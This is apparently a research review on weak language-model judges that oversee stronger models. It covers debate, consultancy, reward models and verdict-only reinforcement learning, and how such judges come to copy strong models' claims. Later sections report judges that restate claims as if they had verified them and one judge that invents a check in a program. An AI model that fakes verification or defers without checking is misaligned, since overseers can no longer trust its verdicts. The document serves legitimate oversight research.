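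The shrinking gradient in the toy is an example of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, then analysed networks trained with log loss and weight decay. They assume a two-class task, a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights, and two features whose learning is coupled. Under these assumptions, making the stronger feature stronger reduces the fully trained network's response to the weaker one. (Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" here mixes predictivity with availability.)

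One of their experiments closely resembles the 90/70 example. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a digit's shape could predict its label at most 75 percent of the time. They also coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 90 percent of the time in one half of the training data and 80 percent in the other. At test time they reversed the colours, so that colour matched the label only 10 percent of the time.

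A network trained in the ordinary way scored 23.7 percent on the test, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The same kind of network trained without colour scored 73 percent. Following colour alone would have given about 10 percent, so the first network had learned something about shape but still mostly followed colour when the two disagreed. Almost every example in the test set corresponds to a conflict case for a judge.

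Pezeshki and colleagues also describe a thought experiment in which a network learns chess from a book where a red arrow marks the best move in every position. The network can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows, and both fit the book perfectly. They argue that learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, but that the network then has no incentive to learn anything else. For a judge that reads the strong model's claims, those claims act as the arrows, and they are present on every question in both training and use. The judge could fail if the claims were removed at test time, but it can also fail when they are present, because some of them are wrong.

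### Judges that reason before the verdict

The classifiers above reach a decision in a single pass. Many recent judges write out their reasoning first, which should make checking easier, because working in steps can let a judge solve problems it couldn't solve at once. Whether a judge learns to check this way depends on the reward. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The algorithm, GRPO, samples several outputs for the same question and compares their rewards. It then makes the whole of each output with an above-average reward more likely, including the reasoning.

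Suppose that in one output the judge works through a proof line by line and finds it correct, and in another it copies the claim that "the solution is rigorous and complete" and accepts. If the proof is correct, both outputs earn a reward of 1, and training reinforces them equally. Their rewards differ only on questions where checking and copying give different verdicts. In the 90/70 example, that happens on 34 of every 100 questions, and copying earns the reward on 27 of those. So on average this reward makes checking less likely.

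Conflict cases also lose their influence as the judge copies more. If the judge checks in one output out of twenty, a group of eight outputs contains a check only about a third of the time. In the other groups, all eight outputs copy the claim and receive the same reward, so none is above average and the update is zero, even when the claim is wrong. Training can still favor checking on questions where the judge's check is more reliable than the claim, if the judge checks often enough on those questions for the reward to affect the updates.

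The *J1* judges had some protection against learning to trust a response's claims, because they compared pairs of responses in which one was better than the other. Both responses are written as if they were good, so believing them doesn't help a judge choose between them. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the trained judges list criteria, write their own reference answers and re-examine the responses for errors, but did not test whether the verdicts depend on these steps. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, the smaller judge reversed its verdict on 37 percent of pairs from a benchmark of verifiable questions, down from 44 percent before training. Such reversals should be rare if the judge has worked out which response is correct.

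Some evidence suggests that the reasoning helps. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained judges purely by reinforcement learning and compared them with a judge fine-tuned on example judgments. The advantage of reinforcement learning was larger in domains where more of the tasks required reasoning. But they compared scores, and a judge can score higher without giving better reasons.

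*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of how a correct verdict can rest on a claim. A user asked for advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. One response had the heading "Under 100 Characters" and kept to the limit, while the other exceeded it. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly chose the first response, citing its "under 100 characters" label as one reason. The larger o3 chose the same response because only that one kept to the limit. A reward based only on the verdict would score both judgments equally.

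In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how training on verdicts alone affects the reasons a model gives. They trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3 this way, then counted how many of each model's correct verdicts came with reasons that missed the main point of a reference explanation.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, before training | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
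| 14B, after verdict-only training | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| 8B, before training | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% |
| 8B, after verdict-only training | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% |

On all three benchmarks, the larger judge's accuracy rose by 1.4 points or less while its reasons got clearly worse. The smaller judge's reasons hardly changed. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the 14B judge only if both its verdict and its reasons were right, the shares fell to 29.2, 14.6 and 26.9 percent. The model was therefore able to give better reasons, but rewarding only the verdict hadn't trained it to do so.

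One weakness of the measure is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judge's reasons matched them, so a sound but different reason could count as unsound. But Wang and colleagues, who compared judges' reasons with those of human annotators, also found a decline under verdict-only training. Their combined reward reversed the decline, and the judge reproduced 37 percent of the human reasons, up from 25 percent. Outputs with the same correct verdict also differ in their reasons, and *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses those differences as a training signal.

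None of these studies trained a judge on a stronger model's claims about its own answer. The nearest experiment trained models to solve problems, not to judge answers. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models on hard mathematics questions, and hid the correct answer in each prompt as the question's index number. The reward overtook that of a model trained without the hint, but performance collapsed when the researchers removed the hint or made it misleading. On questions that a model could solve only with the hint, it tended to settle on its answer early and then write reasoning that led to it, which would have looked like a derivation to a reader. The hidden answer was always right in training, though, so copying it worked even better than copying a strong model's claim would.

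### What pretraining changes

There is a serious objection to treating a language-model judge as a large version of the toy networks used to study simplicity bias. Most of those experiments used networks that started from random weights, whereas the judge has already learned arithmetic, code and a good deal about what a faulty argument looks like. If it already checks some answers without special training, checking may be nearly as easy for it as relying on the claim, and training would only need to reinforce the checking.

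Lai and colleagues' results provide some evidence for this. Among models not trained as judges, the more capable ones usually gave unsound reasons less often, as did most models that reason at length before answering. On HelpSteer3, the rate of unsound reasons was 20.5 percent for the chat version of GPT-5 and 11.7 percent for the version that reasons first. For DeepSeek-V3.2, however, the rate rose from 24.9 to 29.5 percent with reasoning. Developers can also make checking easier. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges to write and run code, which reduces some long calculations to a few lines and makes the results more reliable.

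But pretraining doesn't remove the bias in the cases researchers have tested. Hermann and colleagues found that image networks still relied on a photo's background at the expense of its subject after pretraining on a large image collection. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that simplicity bias appears even in networks that start from pretrained models able to capture complex features. The paper suggests that a network represents simple features many times over, so the final layer gives them too much weight.

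In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that fine-tuning could teach a language-model judge to rely on a surface cue it had not relied on before. Moving the cue did much less damage to an 8-billion-parameter model than to a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

Pretraining also doesn't change what the reward measures, so copying the strong model's claim will usually still earn more than checking it while the strong model is more reliable than the judge. Better checking skills help most if they grow faster than the strong model's answers improve, and a developer who upgrades both models at once may leave the gap between them unchanged.

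## What trained judges and reward models have been found to rely on

The statistics and the toy models predict that training can teach a judge to copy a strong model's claims. A direct test would train one judge that reads those claims and another that doesn't, then compare them on conflict cases. No published experiment seems to have done this, so the case for learned copying is inferred from related results. Some of these show judges or reward models relying on other cues, while others involve a stronger model's claims but don't reward copying them.

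### A shortcut learned from about 250 examples

Xu and Gao provide the clearest evidence that fine-tuning itself can teach a judge a shortcut. Their judges read a step-by-step log of an AI agent's actions and name the step where the agent went wrong, which should require comparing steps. In one log, the agent decides it has accounted for a book and can put it on the sofa, and only the earlier steps show that it never found the book.

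The logs come from ALFAgent, an agent that does household tasks in a text game. The makers of the benchmark planted one error in each run by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at a single step and then letting the run continue. As a side effect, the agent's written reasoning stops at the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is therefore right 99.7 percent of the time without reading a word. (The error's position in the log is not the giveaway, since always picking the second-last step is right in only 2 runs.)

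Untrained judges made little use of this cue. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 each found between 56 and 59 percent of the errors. Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two Qwen models to output the number of the faulty step. They used about 250 labelled runs at a time and tested each model on tasks it had not seen. They trained each model twice with different random seeds.

To move the cue without moving the error, the researchers had another model write a one-sentence purpose for every action after the error. The reasoning then continued to the last step.

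| Judge | Original logs | Reasoning continues past the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B, before fine-tuning | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, after (two runs) | 100.0%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% |
| Qwen 8B, before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 8B, after (two runs) | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% |

On the original logs, the fine-tuned judges beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points, and a developer would have seen no sign of a problem in their scores. The added text might have distracted the judges in some other way, so Xu and Gao also tried a stock sentence with no information about the task. One of the small judges lost 59 points when they added it to every step after the error, but none when they added it to every step before the error. The large judges were less sensitive to this sentence, losing 13 points in one run and 1 in the other.

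The small model seems to have learned almost nothing except the shortcut. The large model's result is more mixed, because it did better than before fine-tuning even with the cue moved. Some of that improvement may come from a second shortcut, the distinctive wording of the planted errors. A simple word-based classifier that scores each step separately, and so can't compare steps, found the error in all 311 original runs and in 91 percent of the edited ones. Xu and Gao caution that some mistakes may be worded plainly enough for a careful reader to spot them from that step alone, in which case relying on the wording would be legitimate.

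Each fine-tuned judge had originally found roughly 310 errors at the point where the reasoning stopped, but at most 26 of those answers followed the cue to the new last step. The other answers that became wrong also landed after the error, mostly toward the end of the log. In both runs of the small model, more than half of them landed on the second-last step. If Xu and Gao had counted only the answers that followed the cue, they would have concluded that the judges hardly used it. The same could happen with a judge that reads a strong model's claims, because reversing the claims might make it much less accurate without reversing its verdicts.

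Planted errors may also be poor training material for finding natural ones. On a second benchmark, Xu and Gao trained a classifier on the internal states of an 8-billion-parameter model. It located 78 percent of planted errors but only 31 percent of those that agents made on their own. DeepSeek V4 Pro, without any training for the task, located 64 percent of the planted errors and 55 percent of the natural ones. However, the two kinds of error came largely from different kinds of task. Among tasks where both occurred in reasonable numbers, the gap between the classifier's two rates shrank to about 9 points, which could be due to chance.

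The end of the reasoning is an accident of how the benchmark was built and contains no claim about correctness, so a judge that relies on it isn't copying. It also predicted the label almost perfectly, which a strong model's claims do not. The fine-tuned judges answered without reasoning first, so a judge that works through the log might learn something different. Still, the 8B model could find half of the errors before fine-tuning, and training made it depend on a cue it had barely used.

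### Reward models without the question

A reward model is a judge that gives each answer a score, which developers use to rank answers or to train other models. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied four reward models that estimate whether a mathematical solution is correct. They altered the reward models' input and measured how the scores changed. In one test, a language model wrote eight solutions to each problem and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four mathematics benchmarks.

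| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question removed | Wrong question | Second half of solution removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.2% | 64.2% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 64.4% | 64.3% |
| Llama 8B, scores whole solutions | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% | 32.6% |
| Llama 8B, scores each step | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% | 29.7% |

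Xu and colleagues conclude that removing the question has minimal impact and that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. With the full input, the Skywork models raise accuracy by only about 2 points, so there is little gain to lose when the question is removed. The Llama reward models raise it by 8 to 10 points, and removing the question reduces that gain by roughly a quarter.

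The reward models that Xu and colleagues tested compare the solution with the question when they have both. Three of the four lost their entire gain when solutions were paired with questions from other problems (the "wrong question" column), which would not have affected a model that ignored the question. Replacing the numbers in a question with random ones changed one model's scores even more, especially on grade-school problems.

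Judges probably manage without seeing the question because a solution usually repeats the quantities it needs. A judge can spot an arithmetic error from the solution alone, but it would struggle to spot a tidy solution to a misread problem, the kind of error a fluent strong model might well make.

This reliance on coherence is different from copying the stated answer. When Xu and colleagues deleted every step and left only the final answer, the scores changed more than when they removed the question or half of the solution. Deleting the steps would have made little difference if the reward model relied on the stated answer alone, so it was responding to the written steps. It may still accept many of the same wrong answers as a copying judge would, because a strong model's mistakes often come with complete and coherent working.

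Small details of the input can affect such tests. *Poolwise* (2026) reports an experiment that paired responses with random prompts. For one 8-billion-parameter reward model, the mismatch had a much smaller effect when the input lacked the formatting marker that normally ends it. A reward model can thus appear to ignore the question because the input is formatted in an unfamiliar way. This limits what a single removal test can establish, though it does not show that Xu and colleagues made this mistake.

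Evidence on stated confidence is closer to the case of a judge reading the strong model's own claims. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) gave reward models the same response with a high confidence score attached and with a low one. All the reward models tested tended to prefer the high-confidence version, some more strongly than others. The quality of the response can't explain this preference, because the response was the same in both versions.

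This is direct evidence that trained reward models respond to what an answer's author says about it. It is weaker evidence of learned copying, because the comparison does not show whether training created the preference or the underlying language model already had it. Preferring the more confident version can also be reasonable if confidence predicts correctness. To show that the preference is harmful, an experiment would need to include confidently wrong answers and check whether the stated confidence leads the reward model to accept them.

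### Training a judge to doubt a lone consultant

An older line of work trained a judge to be less trusting. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time, although the consultants argued for the wrong answer in half of the runs. Michael (2024), in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, described that judge as far too exploitable. A judge that agrees 90 percent of the time in this set-up can be at most 60 percent accurate, because even if it accepts every correct answer, it must also accept 80 percent of the wrong ones.

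Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) wanted a better judge for their experiments, partly to give consultancy a fairer test against debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with their consultant 72 percent of the time, before they trained the consultant to persuade it. The judge was also overconfident when they asked it for a probability, which made it a poor source of reward.

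In one study, the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human judges' decisions in earlier debates and consultancies. The study measured the judge's confidence by the probability it gave to each debater's name, because this was better calibrated than a number the judge wrote out. The questions were about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. The debaters and consultants were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, so their advantage over the judge was access to the story rather than greater ability.

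After fine-tuning, the judge agreed with the initial consultant only 36 percent of the time, although the consultant was right 50 percent of the time. Arnesen and colleagues suspect that agreement was low because the judge's training transcripts came from people and GPT-4-Turbo, whose arguments differed from those of the smaller Llama model. After they trained the consultant to persuade the judge, agreement rose to about 50 percent.

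They compared four ways of presenting the arguments and averaged the judge's accuracy over consultants or debaters at different stages of training:

- 68 percent with one consultant;
- 72 percent when they averaged its confidence over two separate consultancies, one for each answer;
- 75 percent when it read both consultants' arguments together;
- 77 percent with a debate, in which each side could reply to the other.

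Most of the advantage of debate over a single consultant came from showing the judge a case for both answers. The chance to reply added only 2 points.

With one consultant, 68 percent accuracy and 50 percent agreement would mean that the judge accepts about 68 percent of correct positions and 32 percent of wrong ones. The difference between these rates, Youden's *J*, would be 0.36, compared with at most 0.2 for a judge that agrees 90 percent of the time. So fine-tuning can make a judge less likely to accept a single consultant's claims without making it reject everything.

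However, Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge with a consultant that was right only half of the time, so copying its answers was useless. Their result therefore doesn't show what happens when the claims are usually right, which is the case that worries developers. If the consultant had argued for its own answer and been right 90 percent of the time, the same fine-tuning might have made the judge more trusting. The labels were also human decisions, so the judge may have learned to imitate human scepticism.

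Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability that claims made in a debate were true, but the models' calibration did not steadily improve. The smallest model's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. Noisy labels and limited computing power may explain much of the failure. This small null result is not evidence that the models copied claims.

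### The nearest experiment to a direct test

George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024) came closest to the needed comparison in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*. They reduced difficult multiple-choice questions to two options, the correct answer and the most plausible wrong one. They fine-tuned two judges from the same model on the same 500 questions, one with debates between two copies of GPT-4o and a "blind" one without the debates. They then tested both judges on 1,000 questions, showing each debate twice, with the order of the debaters swapped the second time.

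| Judge's input | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o mini judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Question and GPT-4o debate | 73.2% | 79.3% |
| Question and debate with the best of four arguments at each turn | 75.2% | 79.8% |

Both judges got more answers right when they could read the debates. The gain seems to depend on the quality of the arguments, because a GPT-3.5 judge reading debates between copies of GPT-3.5 scored 69.8 percent, barely more than the blind judge. Fine-tuning also mattered, since a GPT-3.5 judge without it never beat the blind judge, whichever debaters it read.

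A judge can't simply adopt GPT-4o's answer in a debate where a separate copy of GPT-4o argues for each answer. George and colleagues report overall accuracy, without separating out the questions GPT-4o would have answered incorrectly on its own. The higher scores could come from checking the arguments or from cues in how GPT-4o argues for an answer it would choose on its own.

The experiment also produced the opposite failure. When George and colleagues trained judges on debates between models ranging in skill from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, reading the debates did not help. The researchers suspect that the judge had learned to ignore the debates. If so, training can make a judge disregard a stronger model's arguments when those arguments are too unreliable to be useful.

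The same experiment shows how well a judge could have done by copying in a different set-up. A version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned and tested without debates, answered 79.8 percent of the questions correctly. A weak judge that could see that model's answers and always copied them would have got the same score without reading any arguments. That score equals the best result that either weak judge achieved with the debates.

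The evidence for learned copying therefore has to come from separate experiments. Xu and Gao show that fine-tuning can make a language-model judge depend on a convenient cue, and Elasky and colleagues found that untrained judges sometimes restate a claim as if that verified it. Training can reasonably be expected to strengthen this habit when copying is rewarded, though how much is unknown. Results from Arnesen and colleagues' judge suggest that the habit can weaken when the training data don't reward it.

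A modest change to George and colleagues' design would test this. One judge would read the answer GPT-4o chose instead of a debate, while the blind judge would still see only the question. The experimenters would then compare the two judges on the questions GPT-4o got wrong. If the judge that reads the answers did much worse on these than the blind judge, it would be giving up correct verdicts in favour of GPT-4o's claims.

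This result alone would not show that training had stopped the judge from learning to check. In the 90/70 example, even a judge that weighs the evidence perfectly gets every conflict case wrong, because its check is too weak to outweigh the claim. The experimenters would also have to test the first judge with GPT-4o's answers hidden. If it then matched the blind judge, it could still check but had been giving the claim more weight. If it did worse, reading the claims in training had probably kept it from learning to check, although the experimenters would have to rule out confusion from the unfamiliar input.

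## How weaker judges treat a stronger model's testimony

Training a judge starts from how the language model already responds to a more capable model's claim that an answer is right. The evidence on these initial responses comes from judges that researchers prompted but did not train for the task.

The consultancy experiments of 2024 suggested that weaker judges put a good deal of trust in stronger models. Khan and colleagues' judge usually sided with the strongest consultants, whether they were right or wrong. But agreement rates can't show whether a judge followed the argument or only repeated its conclusion.

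### Five pairings of strong model and judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for that difference in what judges write before their verdicts. They used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests decide whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few example grids before and after an unstated transformation, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. One copy of the strong model proposed an answer and another critiqued it. The judge came from the same model family and was worse at the task.

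*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and lists the judges' scores in full. The table gives the judges' macro-F1 scores for code and puzzles. The percentages are the share of problems each model solves on its own.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Answer only | Answer and defence | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
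| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

### What the strong model's defence adds

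The clearest sign of deference is in the Opus pairing, where Opus 4.5 judged the same Opus 4.6 answers with and without a defence. Opus 4.6 solved 72 of 119 puzzles and got 47 wrong. The published error rates imply that Opus 4.5 accepted 47 of the correct answers and 19 of the wrong ones when it saw the answer alone, but 69 of the correct answers and 33 of the wrong ones after it read Opus 4.6's defence.

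With the defence, the judge became more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right from wrong. Its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers both rose by about 30 points, so Youden's *J*, the difference between the two rates, barely changed, going from 0.25 to 0.26. Accuracy rose from 63 to 70 percent only because most of the answers were correct.

On olympiad-style mathematics problems, Elasky and colleagues found that reading a defence as well as the answer lowered the judge's macro-F1 in all three pairings they tested. It fell from 0.641 to 0.535 for the larger Qwen pairing, from 0.750 to 0.682 for gpt-oss and from 0.625 to 0.541 for the smaller Qwen pairing. They also read the transcripts and found much more false agreement when the judge had read a defence.

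On code, by contrast, the defence changed macro-F1 by at most 3 points, and improved it for the larger Qwen pairing. So reading a stronger model's defence doesn't always make a judge more gullible. More advocacy also didn't make up for the lack of an opponent. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants on the code problems, each defending its own answer, the larger Qwen pairing showed no clear gain and the smaller one got worse by 5.6 points.

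### What a critic changes

Compared with consultancy, adding a critic raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points for the larger Qwen pairing on code, 14.0 for Gemini and 15.7 for Opus. The changes for the other two pairings, +1.4 and −0.2 points, were not distinguishable from zero, though the experiment could have missed a true gain of about 3 to 5 points.

Most of the gain from a full debate came from judges rejecting more wrong programs. The Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted about 61 percent of the wrong programs when it read only a defence, and about 33 percent when it read a full debate. For Opus 4.5, the share fell from 70 to 47 percent. The gpt-oss judge accepted about 42 percent either way. The critic's opening speech was enough to produce these gains, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable.

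The rebuttals did change the verdicts of the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, moving 104 from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, but they had almost no effect on its error rate. The judge accepted more correct programs and more wrong ones, much as Opus 4.5 did after reading a defence.

A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 is higher for whichever format yields a more even mix of verdicts, even if the verdicts are random. The researchers replied that random verdicts with the same acceptance rates would produce a gap of about 1 point between debate and consultancy on the larger Qwen pairing, far less than the 14 they had found. Balanced accuracy also rose by 13 to 14 points for the three pairings that benefited, so the mix of verdicts doesn't explain the result.

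Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's speech as a claim to verify instead of testimony to summarise. If the critic objects that "this program fails when *n* is 3", a judge that verifies runs the program with that value, while one that summarises reports that the critic raised an objection and the proposer answered it, and then picks a side.

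### How often the judges checked

To measure this, the researchers gave transcripts to Claude Opus with a questionnaire. It asked, for example, whether the judge had done its own derivation and whether it had relied on the speakers' statements. They sorted the answers into four kinds of reasoning:

- verification, where the judge does its own work, such as tracing the program or building a counterexample;
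- shortcut, where it relies on the transcript without that work, for instance by restating a speaker's claim as if this verified it;
- frame inheritance, where it does some work but tests the answer against the proposer's account of the problem instead of the problem itself;
- rationalisation, where it constructs an explanation for a wrong verdict.

For the puzzles, they reviewed every transcript. For code, they sampled about 20 transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing's runs in each of four groups (correct and mistaken acceptances, and correct and mistaken rejections), then reviewed the same problems for the other two pairings. The table shows how often the judge verified when its verdict was correct.

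| Judge | Answer only | Answer and defence | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The three judges that benefited from debate verified in 78 to 100 percent of these verdicts. The gpt-oss judge verified in 67 to 82 percent without a critic but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. Its macro-F1 hardly changed, so a developer who watched only that score would not have noticed that the judge had largely stopped checking.

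The gpt-oss judge had some reason to check programs less carefully when the critic agreed with the proposer. They agreed on 82 percent of the programs, so the judge usually saw two copies of a stronger model endorsing the same answer. The program was correct in 79 percent of those cases, compared with 68 percent overall. The critic's agreement was therefore some evidence that a program was correct, but it was not enough to replace the judge's own work, because the critic was slightly worse than the unaided judge at classifying answers.

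Each of these rates rests on 51 to 89 verdicts, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 to 13 points, and no person checked the labels. Elasky and colleagues point out that a reviewer with a constant bias would still find the large contrasts, such as the fall from 82 to 16 percent. That argument doesn't hold if the reviewer is biased towards particular models, and Claude Opus was also grading Opus 4.5, which has the highest rates in the table. The drop within gpt-oss is therefore more reliable evidence than the ranking of the judges.

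### How judges come to accept wrong answers

The mistaken acceptances are closer to what this report calls copying. On code, the reviewer found shortcuts in 92 to 100 percent of the false positives from the gpt-oss and Qwen3-4B judges. Most often, the judge had restated the strong model's claims as though that verified them. The reviewer also described 30 to 75 percent of Qwen3-4B's correct rejections, depending on the format, as lucky, because the judge hadn't done the work to justify them.

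In one problem, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right output was 1. The critic named this input in its last speech. The gpt-oss judge then wrote a table of test cases and, in the row for zero, claimed that the program had a special case that printed 1. The program had no such case. The judge declared the critic mistaken and accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99. A reader would have to compare the table with the program to discover that the judge's apparent check wasn't a real one.

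On the puzzles, the reviewer attributed 89 to 100 percent of false positives to frame inheritance. On one puzzle, Opus 4.6 described the answer as a pattern of four quadrants, each a copy or reflection of the input, and its grid had 165 wrong cells. Opus 4.5, the judge, confirmed that the rows the defence had already covered fitted the description and accepted the grid. One of the puzzle's examples contradicted the rule, but the judge never tested the rule on it. In a debate about the same puzzle, the critic raised an objection and then dropped it, but the judge tested the objection against all the examples and rejected the grid.

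Frame inheritance is partway between copying and checking. The judge works through the answer and would notice a mistake in applying the strong model's stated rule, but it accepts the rule itself without checking it. A developer who looked only at whether the judge had shown its own working would probably miss this.

The later post is more pessimistic than the paper about the judges that appear to verify. Elasky and colleagues compared each judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pairing, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. For gpt-oss, it was 0.903 and 0.564. They conclude that the judges were probably accepting the critic's claims without checking them, even though the prompts told them to verify.

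"Rubber-stamping" is too strong a term for this behavior, because a judge that always copied the critic would have a recall of 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong, whereas these judges resisted a mistaken critic about half of the time. The questions that defeat the critic are also likely to be harder for the judge, so recall would drop somewhat even without deference. Still, a recall of 0.466 is poor for a judge working independently. The Qwen3.5-35B judge showed verification in 97 to 98 percent of its correct verdicts after hearing a critic, but given that recall, visible verification is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it.

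The two conditions for a useful debate are hard to separate because both hold in the same three pairings and fail in the other two. Either one alone might explain the results. Elasky and colleagues call the explanation a hypothesis because they have only five pairings. Every judge also shared a model family with its proposer and critic, so the three may tend to miss the same errors.

### When the consultant is wrong half of the time

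In those experiments the strong model defended its own answer, which was usually right, so a judge that trusted it was usually right too. Carro and colleagues instead assigned the model a position to defend. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the government either banned the flights and so constrained an existing market, or funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unviable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one assigned statement as a lone consultant, or for both sides in a debate.

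Each judge chose a statement before and after the arguments, so the experiment records changes of mind as well as final accuracy. Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among 80 who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change well within chance. About as many people in this second group switched away from the correct answer as switched to it, yet the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

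The human improvement is significant, but the debate group started below chance, and its final 53 correct answers out of 92 are not clearly better than guessing. The debate and consultancy groups are also harder to compare because they had different people in them, and the consultancy group started about 10 points higher.

The model judges began with much more knowledge, and their results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent after debates, which could be chance, and from 84.4 to 76.6 percent after consultancy, which was statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent after debates, largely because it favoured whichever argument came first, which is neither deference to a speaker nor persuasion by an argument. It was right 68 percent of the time when the correct side went first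 and 27 percent when the incorrect side did.

A judge defers if it adopts an answer because the consultant gave it, and is persuaded if the consultant's reasons change its mind. An experiment to separate the two would need judges who see which statement the consultant chose but no argument for it. Carro and colleagues had no such condition, but their counts show that Sonnet 4 did not always copy the consultant, since a judge that did would have scored 50 percent. Assuming every change of mind went towards the consultant, Sonnet 4 gave up a correct answer in only about a quarter of the cases where the consultant argued against it.

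A second version of the experiment comes closer to isolating deference. In the system prompt, the researchers gave Sonnet 4 either a true or a false general belief about each topic. After consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92 to 75 percent with the true belief and rose from 11 to 21 percent with the false one. Carro and colleagues interpret this as the judge deferring to the only advocate, whatever it believed beforehand. After debate, accuracy went from 91 to 93 percent with the true belief and from 13 to 8 percent with the false one, changes too small to distinguish from chance.

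Persuasion would produce the same pattern, because a judge given only one side sees no reasons for the other. The prompt also told the judge to revise its belief if it met strong enough reasons, so some of the movement may just come from following that instruction. The comparison does suggest that Sonnet 4 moves towards a stronger model's position more readily when nobody contradicts that model.

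### Ability, prompt or task

Skill at judging matters, but it isn't the same as skill at solving the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solves only 13 percent of its puzzles, while gpt-oss-20B solves 59 percent of its programming problems, yet Gemini verified far more often after hearing a critic. A poor solver can still be a careful judge, perhaps because a puzzle rule is easy to test against the examples once someone has stated it.

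Elasky and colleagues tested the effect of judge ability more directly by replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B while keeping the answers and speeches the same. The swap raised macro-F1 from 0.661 to 0.801 when the judge saw only the answer, but didn't noticeably improve it when the judge saw a full debate. The more capable judge therefore needed the critic less, but it was the same model as the proposer, so this remedy amounts to not using a weaker judge.

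Prompting is cheaper, but the original prompt for code already told judges to trace the program themselves and to treat the proposer's defence as biased. gpt-oss-20B verified in fewer than a third of its correct verdicts after hearing a critic all the same. When the researchers removed these and other sceptical instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge got better at assessing a defended answer, from 0.692 to 0.774, while the gpt-oss judge got worse in every format. (Part of the gpt-oss decline came from badly formatted verdicts.)

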